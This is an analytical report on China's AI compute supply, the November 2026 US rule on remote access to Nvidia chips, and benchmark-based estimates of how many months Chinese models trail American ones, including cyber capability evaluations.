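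Reports differ on whether DeepSeek has begun training V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects full training on the Ascend 950 in 2027. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times cites people familiar with the matter who say that training on Ascend is already under way. Both could be right if DeepSeek is now doing smaller trial runs. Huawei's delivery schedule for large 950DT systems also fits a main run in 2027.

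DeepSeek seems to be short of chips. Since mid-November it has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, and the Journal's sources say it did so to free computing power for training.

By a rough calculation, 20,000 Ascend 950DTs running at 30% of their 16-bit peak could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in about 34 days. DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000 of these chips, so it could attempt a much larger run for V5 if Huawei delivers them. It would then have to keep many more processors working together than in any documented Ascend run.

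DeepSeek's inference results also suggest roughly how fast the 950DT might train. Arithmetic speed limits both training and prefill, so prefill is a better guide to training speed than decode is. In prefill, the 950DT processed 26,030 tokens a second and Nvidia's Blackwell 77,740, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. If the ratio is similar in training, DeepSeek would need about three 950DTs to match each Blackwell chip, not counting any extra time lost to failures.

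Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts on November 19 that the company was already training the next generation of Qwen on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head (TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026)). Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max three days earlier, so he probably meant Qwen4.5 or Qwen5, which the company expects to have 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters.

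IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026) reports that T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, has shipped 560,000 AI chips in total. Its V900, due in the first quarter of 2027, should be three times as fast as the current M890 and have 216 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba's CEO, Wu Yongming, said that more capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of new models "more controllable", according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*.

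Neither article gives the number of chips in use or says whether they are doing all of the training. Alibaba also has a reason to promote T-Head, which it plans to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. But VietTimes reports that Alibaba expects to pretrain and post-train most of its future models entirely on Chinese chips. If so, the effort to replace Nvidia in training no longer depends on Huawei alone.

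### CANN and the case for forced use

Nvidia's advantage in training comes partly from CUDA, the software platform that most AI developers build on. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, contains a library of ready-made operations, a compiler that translates models into instructions for the chip, and software that lets chips exchange data. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that another program connects CANN to PyTorch, the standard tool for writing AI models. China Telecom instead used MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch.

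A developer who uses only common operations may hardly notice the difference. New operations, such as V4's sparse attention, are harder because CANN may have no fast version of them. An engineer then has to write one and control in detail how data moves through the chip. *SLAI T-Rex* adds that CUDA has far more public code to learn from, which helps AI coding tools as well as people. Popular programs also tend to support CUDA first. The Ascend version of vLLM, widely used software for running models, is a separate project with only some of the original's features.

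Some people argue that US restrictions will overcome this weakness by forcing Chinese companies to use Ascend, because more users would find more bugs, write more of the missing software and give Huawei a reason to fix the rest. A Tencent executive quoted by IT之家 expects the limits on Nvidia chips to shift research and development toward Chinese suppliers. Liu Dingding, an analyst quoted in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, says small companies can now build on DeepSeek's Ascend software instead of starting from scratch.

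There is good evidence that intensive use improves the software. DeepSeek recently raised the 950DT's decode speed from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second by using a new version of CANN and improving its own code. Part of that gain came from spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32. In September DeepSeek released programming tools that it developed with Huawei's help on a system of 128 Ascend 950s, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026).

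It is less clear how far the improvement will spread. Much of the work in *SLAI T-Rex* is specific to V4's design, and a model with a different kind of attention would need new programs. TileLang, the language DeepSeek uses for its kernels, should reduce this effort because the same code can run on several brands of chip. But that also makes it easier to go back to Nvidia if its chips become available again.

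Better software can close only part of the gap. Raising MFU from 12% to 34% almost tripled the useful output of the Shenzhen cluster, but raising it to 45% would add only about a third. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Wall Street Journal that losing access to American technology could make Chinese companies take domestic chips more seriously, but said "It is going to take a while."

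## The November 2026 rule on rented Nvidia chips

While Huawei and China Telecom were training models on Ascend, most of China's top AI companies still built their flagship models on Nvidia hardware, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Many rented it in data centers outside China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The US bars sales of Blackwell chips to China, so the developers must have rented them or used smuggled ones. Such models show what efficient design can do but aren't evidence of how capable Chinese chips are.

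### How much Nvidia hardware China uses

ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad equal to about 1.2 million H100s. That is over a third more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year. The rented computing power made up about a fifth of China's total supply, but a third of the supply suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips usually sit in larger clusters.

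ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and in April it had put the rented share of the total at more than a third. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the share at nearly a quarter, according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, an Economist article in the Hindustan Times. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, account for about 94% of the overseas data center capacity that Epoch AI tracks and links to Chinese tenants. Renting is therefore easier to observe than smuggling, although researchers often have to infer who the tenants are.

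The Institute for Progress attributes another fifth of China's computing power to smuggled chips. A fifth of China's supply would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's figures. SemiAnalysis estimates in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting models that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. At the 2 kilowatts per processor of Nvidia's GB200 rack, that much power would run about 750,000 Blackwell chips, equal to roughly 1.7 million H100s, though a mix with older chips would have less computing power. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but both are rough because smugglers hide their trade.

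Renting and smuggling can also overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, and US authorities suspect it of also sending some into China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, says Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, while ChinaTalk puts the figure at $7.5 billion or more. Grunewald thinks rented and smuggled chips together "probably" make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

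The rest consists of Chinese chips and Nvidia chips that companies bought legally. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, but the size of these stockpiles is uncertain, and the number of chips can be a misleading measure of computing power. If all of the roughly 2.2 million Nvidia chips delivered in China in 2025 were H20s, they would have the arithmetic speed of only about 330,000 H100s, though they would be far more useful than those H100s for generating text. Licensed H200s have added little so far because Beijing has let in few of them.

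### How renting got around the earlier rules

In October 2023 the US barred companies from exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not say whether this included chips that stayed outside China while a Chinese company used them over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

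Renting chips seemed legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover sales of computing capacity. The bureau reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

The Bureau now says the 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements. According to Holland & Knight, these include cases where a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data center's computing power remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past rentals contestable.

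The Bureau's authority over future rentals is also open to question. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not, so an opponent of the new rule could argue that the Bureau acted without the power it had asked Congress for.

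The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026). It came out only days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports. (Huang has since returned.)

### What the rule requires

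Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if it knows the data center will give Chinese companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips. The limit also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in China and to customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

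An Nvidia B200 performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The limit is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| B300 | 54,000 | about 220 |

The limit is equivalent to fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would be 2.7 times the limit. With 760 H800s, roughly the limit, a company could still repeat V3's main training in about five months, but V4-Pro's pretraining would take about 14 months at the same efficiency. The limit is also low enough to apply to large inference services.

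The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work over a network as a single system, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. The limit also applies to renting through a foreign company if the supplier has reason to know that this company is training models for a Chinese one. Suppliers must obtain information about a data center's customers. If the operator refuses to provide enough, the rule presumes that the supplier knew about the Chinese use.

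The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data center that starts giving Chinese customers more than the permitted amount needs a license for the change of use. Operators that were already doing so before November 19 have until February 17, 2027 to get one, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The Bureau will decide case by case. ChinaTalk says the Bureau has not stated what factors it will consider, which makes it hard to predict how much renting will continue.

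Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license whoever the end customer is, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US. (The same document tightened the packaging rules.)

A potentially major exemption lets Chinese companies rent any amount of computing power if they use it only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, and the systems don't generate text, images or video. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that has a leading short-video platform and that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so enforcing the exemption's limits depends on how well the Bureau can check what customers do with them. Operators have to report the customer's name and the amount of computing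 power, but this doesn't prove what the customer used it for.

### The first effects

In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. Suppliers and lenders reacted to the rule within days. Bankers began reassessing plans to finance Nvidia chips that Singapore's Aolani Cloud would buy to serve ByteDance, the Wall Street Journal reported. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

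By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may still go ahead if the Bureau grants licenses. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the region now has spare computing capacity.

The effect on models will take longer to appear. Existing providers are still within the 90-day period, and any model released by early December was mostly trained before the rule. Delays in late 2026 may also have other causes. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that shortages of computing power had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year.

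Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better defenses against distillation had partly caused its delay, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was therefore late before the rule could have had much effect. In late November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large.

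Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a person with knowledge of its operations. The same person thought Kimi K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027, a year after K3. Both forecasts assume a complete cutoff, which has not happened.

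Larger companies expect delays as well. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. But these companies have other income and large stockpiles, while smaller developers need to release new models regularly to attract investors.

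Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, said the effect on application developers had been minimal, according to Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*, a summary of a Straits Times report. Most companies that only build applications use models that others have trained. The rule could still affect them later if new models are delayed or if model developers have too few chips to serve them.

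### How much computing power China could lose

ChinaTalk modeled how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Every additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would add a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop more than half of rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in ChinaTalk's headline. About half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from uncertainty about the share the rule would stop, which depends on licenses, the recommender exemption and evasion.

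Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, considers a stricter policy in which the US also stops smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200s. In 2027, the computing power installed in the US would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. China would therefore lose about half its supply, which agrees with Grunewald's estimate for rented and smuggled chips. By 2030, the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending on how fast China increases its own chip production.

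Enforcement may fall well short of this. ChinaTalk doubted that the Commerce Department would apply the rule after Huang's return. However, the government put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist on November 23, and the Bureau issued guidance on December 1 confirming the February deadline, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

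### China's objections and the remaining routes

China's Commerce Ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that on November 17 the ministry warned of countermeasures if the US acted unilaterally. A significant response is unlikely until after Xi and Trump meet in Miami, according to Sinocism's *Kim visit ends; PBoC on AI financing; Nvidia-gate*. Beijing itself has kept out most H200s, so it may mind losing access to Nvidia chips less than Chinese AI companies do.

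China could partly make up for the loss of rented computing power by admitting the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong. They would replace about half of it, though they are a generation older than the Blackwell chips developers prefer.

Chinese companies are also looking for capacity elsewhere. Moonshot has stepped up its search in Europe, and a consultant quoted in the Economist article thinks intermediaries may be able to lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule covers those places too, so large rentals there would need a license or have to conceal the customer. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that such arrangements are risky and that clusters large enough for training are hard to find. Data centers inside the US are a gap in the rule for now, but ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

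### Will the rule speed up the move to Chinese chips?

Nvidia's Huang has long argued that China should remain dependent on American technology, saying that controls encourage it to build its own. The new rule has given Chinese developers another reason to adapt their models to domestic chips. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to Reuters' source. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that developers who had already adapted would have a head start, and that the industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

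But Beijing's limits on H200 imports and DeepSeek's work with Huawei show that China had chosen this direction before November. The rule probably matters most for developers such as Moonshot, which had been able to postpone the switch by renting Nvidia chips abroad.

Extra demand also can't raise production much in the short term, since Huawei already couldn't make enough chips for the Chinese market in September. One of China's largest data centers, a site in Inner Mongolia with many of Huawei's newest chips, has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest US data center, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited by the Journal.

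The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, compared with 40% in 2025. Part of that rise could come from losing Nvidia's chips. If China added 40 domestic chips and 60 Nvidia chips in one year, then 40 domestic chips and only 4 from Nvidia in another, the domestic share would rise from 40% to 91% even though the number of domestic chips stayed the same.

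## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Chip shortages matter to Chinese developers mainly because they can lead to weaker models. Analysts usually measure the gap with American models in months, counting from when the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese one is now. Estimates published in 2026 range from a few weeks to a year.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

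In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It weighted the domains equally and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks, which produces the weights in the table.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 20% | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 20% | 79% | 46% |
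| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 10% | 78% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 10% | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 10% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10% | 96% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | 20% together | 96–100% | 96–97% |

A simple average of these percentages would depend on how many easy questions each benchmark contains. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. In the version CAISI chose, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

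chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A program estimates the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results, so models can be compared even if they did not take exactly the same tests.

CAISI converts ability into points, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro has 800 points, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week, has 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by:

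3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

(CAISI's later reports give the scale as a factor of 10 for every 400 points, which would make it about 14.)

A twelvefold gap in odds is a smaller gap in success rates, and its size depends on how hard the task is. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4-Pro's odds are then 0.72 to 1, so it succeeds 42% of the time. On a harder task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4-Pro succeeds 7% of the time.

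The last step is to find an older American model with the same score. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. The best American score rose by roughly 460 points in that time, or almost 60 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4-Pro is 28 points either way, which is only about half a month of progress at that rate.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then only about two months old.

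### Objections to CAISI's method

V4-Pro was far behind GPT-5.5 on only three of the nine benchmarks, but those three carry half the total weight. On the other six, the two models differed by at most 7 percentage points. Giving less weight to hacking puzzles and abstract reasoning would have shortened the estimated lag.

Outsiders also can't fully check the result. CAISI has not published PortBench, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps secret the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used. V4-Pro's score on the hacking puzzles is an estimate from a sample of the tasks. CAISI may not be neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls.

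CAISI took steps to make the comparison fair. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4-Pro did badly. It gave all the models the same agent software and controlled how many tokens they could use. It ran V4-Pro on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked this setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA score.

These steps leave some doubts. GPQA consists of short exam questions, so reproducing that score would not reveal a fault that appears only in long tasks. A token limit can also disadvantage a model that thinks at greater length. *China is having another AI moment*, an Economist article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, mentions a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get about the same result.

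CAISI shows little sign, though, of looking only for bad news about China. It found that DeepSeek's earlier models cost more and performed worse than American ones, but it later found V4-Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests.

A second evaluation shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, compared with eight in the first evaluation. But CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4-Pro did worst, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as better at coding than Opus 4.7, but on PortBench it scored 42%, no better than V4-Pro and below the 60% scored by Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7.

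### Longer records and other tests

Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the two countries' best models for every day from 2023 to about the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range from 4 to 14. The longest lag was behind OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months over the first five months of 2026. This comparison is nearly the same as one between China and the US, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But Epoch AI used a lenient rule that counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the measurement. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the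 lag would have been six months.

Epoch AI also measured an average gap of 8 points on its index. It reports that the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap equals about seven months. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months.

In *How far behind are open models?*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and others compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, looking separately at public and private ones. For each score on a benchmark, they measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached them 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

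By spring 2026, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gaps were nearly the same when only Chinese open models were counted. The simplest explanation for the difference between public and private benchmarks is that developers train their models on the public questions or on very similar tasks. These results agree with CAISI's finding for V4-Pro and come from researchers outside the US government.

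The private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, however. Some testers run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped its models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on 70 short tasks and by almost seven in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would soon match the big improvement in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April. It also thought it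 had slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tried to maximise their performance.

### The summer of 2026

The gap seemed to close quickly in June and July. In mid-June, V4-Pro was one of the two best open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis (2026) Intelligence Index, with 44 points, 16 fewer than Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 then took fourth place. Elon Musk predicted that China would match Fable 5 by the first quarter of 2027, while Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, thought it would do so in 2026 (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*).

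Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. It scored 57 on the index, placing third and three points behind Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It also became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard, where people compare web pages made by different models, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. Counterpoint Research lists ratings of 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, K3 would win about 57% of direct comparisons with Fable 5.

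Training on public questions can't easily explain all of K3's success. Artificial Analysis reports in *Kimi K3* that the model came second on AA-Briefcase, an office-work test that uses only private data, with a rating of 1,543 against 1,574 for Fable 5.

Some observers concluded the gap had almost disappeared. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at "a matter of weeks". RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, judged that Kimi K3 exceeded or nearly matched the best publicly released American models, but noted that the tests left out Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model unavailable to the public. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese model this capable to take at least another six months.

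According to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the gap had fallen to a record low of 6% in June, the month before K3 came out. It was 9% in May and 10% to 15% in the preceding year. These figures compare test scores, which can be close on easy tests even when abilities are not. GLM-5.2 scored 81 on one test of work in a computer terminal, against 85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a harder test, Terminal-Bench 3.0, it scored 4.6%, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 28.3%, well below the 42.7% of Anthropic's Opus 5.

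In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag in several ways. Of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot had published results, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber skills or reading long texts. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or about six months based on the two countries' long-term trends.

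The forecasts differ just as much. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never catch up on Epoch AI's. scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic about open models in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis report. They divided the history of language models into three eras and argued that open models took half as long in each new era to match its first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six.

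Three eras are very few data points for a trend. The comparison also covers only the first model of each era, and American companies have released newer models by the time others match it. OpenAI and Anthropic now release a new model every 51 days on average, so they had time for nearly three more releases while Chinese developers were catching up with Opus 4.5. K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of benchmarks, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

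Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes such tuning as common throughout the industry, with many companies buying training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. The article still describes GLM-5.3 as probably narrower than Fable or GPT Sol.

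### Kimi K3 and exploit development

K3 did much worse at exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes jointly tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the program that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to making it run arbitrary code.

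| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 57% (Mythos Preview) |
| Flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |

CAISI had measured Mythos Preview's 57% in its evaluation of GLM-5.2, where Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. K3's overall score was therefore not very far below those of good American models, but K3 could not complete the last and most dangerous stage.

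The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability was based only on ExploitBench, which covers flaws in a single program, but K3 was also well behind in the separate network attack test. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do, not what ordinary customers can get from them.

This weakness could be due to distillation from models that refuse most hacking requests or to a lack of effort by Moonshot, neither of which has much to do with chips.

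### The wider gap in November

Chinese models remained close to American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3 and K3 at 60 points, GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Opus 5 at 63. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported 65 points for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two.

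Part of the change comes from the index itself. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training and should be at least as capable, yet it scored 13 points lower than K3 did in August. K3's score rose three points between July and August, probably because Artificial Analysis changed the models that grade the answers.

According to Artificial Analysis, the newer version of the index has ten tests, including AA-Briefcase, a harder terminal test and AA-Omniscience. AA-Omniscience measures how often a model invents answers, a known weakness of K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a hallucination rate of 51% for K3, up from 39% for its predecessor.

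American companies had also released several stronger models since July. Measuring how much these widened the gap would require scoring July's and November's models on the same version of the index, because the two published totals do not show how many points Fable 5.2 lost to the harder tests. The change from three points in July to 18 in November therefore does not show that the gap grew sixfold.

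A separate measurement from the second half of the year found a typical gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matched the score closed models had reached on Epoch AI's cyber index six to seven months earlier. The measurement covers only cyber skills, though Tom's Hardware treats it as a gap in general intelligence. The site forecasts a lag of up to nine months, starting from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. That forecast depends on how much the new limits on chips and distillation slow Chinese developers.

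### Why the estimates disagree

The table shows the shortest and longest lag for three Chinese models.

| Model | Shortest lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 2 months, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 8 months, on nine benchmarks, some of them unpublished |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months, on a general index and on short cyber tasks | 12 months, on a private test of common sense |
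| Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months, on a general index | About 6 months, by the trend in an index adjusted for difficulty |

Private tests usually show a longer lag than public ones, but K3's result on AA-Briefcase is an exception. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese models often do well on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers, such as mathematics and coding, and less well on tasks that are open-ended or require judgment over a long time. An average over many tasks hides these differences and depends on how many tests of each kind it includes.

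Estimates also differ depending on when the lag is measured, because it grows every day until a new Chinese model comes out and then drops suddenly. Measuring on the day of K3's release will give a smaller gap than averaging over the year, as Epoch AI does. Comparing only publicly released models also leaves out those that American companies keep private. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that one could argue for a lag of four to seven months, but only by ignoring the Mythos models and GLM-5.2's distillation from Claude, among other things.

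Release dates can be a misleading measure of the lag, because companies often hold back a finished model for testing. Cloutier and colleagues say that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Chinese developers test their models for less time, the true lag is longer than release dates indicate. scaling01 estimates that this could add about a month to the lag.

### Did the export controls cause the lag?

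Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so a shrinking lag does not prove that the controls failed. The lag might have shrunk faster without them. Comparing it with the lag before the controls would help, but Epoch AI's data begin in January 2023, three months after the first rules. Since then, the lag has ranged from four to 14 months, while the US mostly tightened the rules.

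The lag also depends on how fast American companies improve their models. If they spend more or find a better training method, Chinese models fall further behind even if nothing changes in China. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. A seven-month lag equals about 8 points on Epoch AI's index when progress is 14 points a year, but almost 15 points at 25 points a year, which is scaling01's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace.

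Chinese developers have reduced the lag partly by means that do not depend on Chinese chips. They trained many leading models on Nvidia hardware that they had bought earlier, rented abroad or obtained from smugglers. The lag of those models therefore reflects the controls as the US enforced them, including the loopholes. Distillation and published research also make it easier to follow other developers than to lead them, whatever chips a company has.

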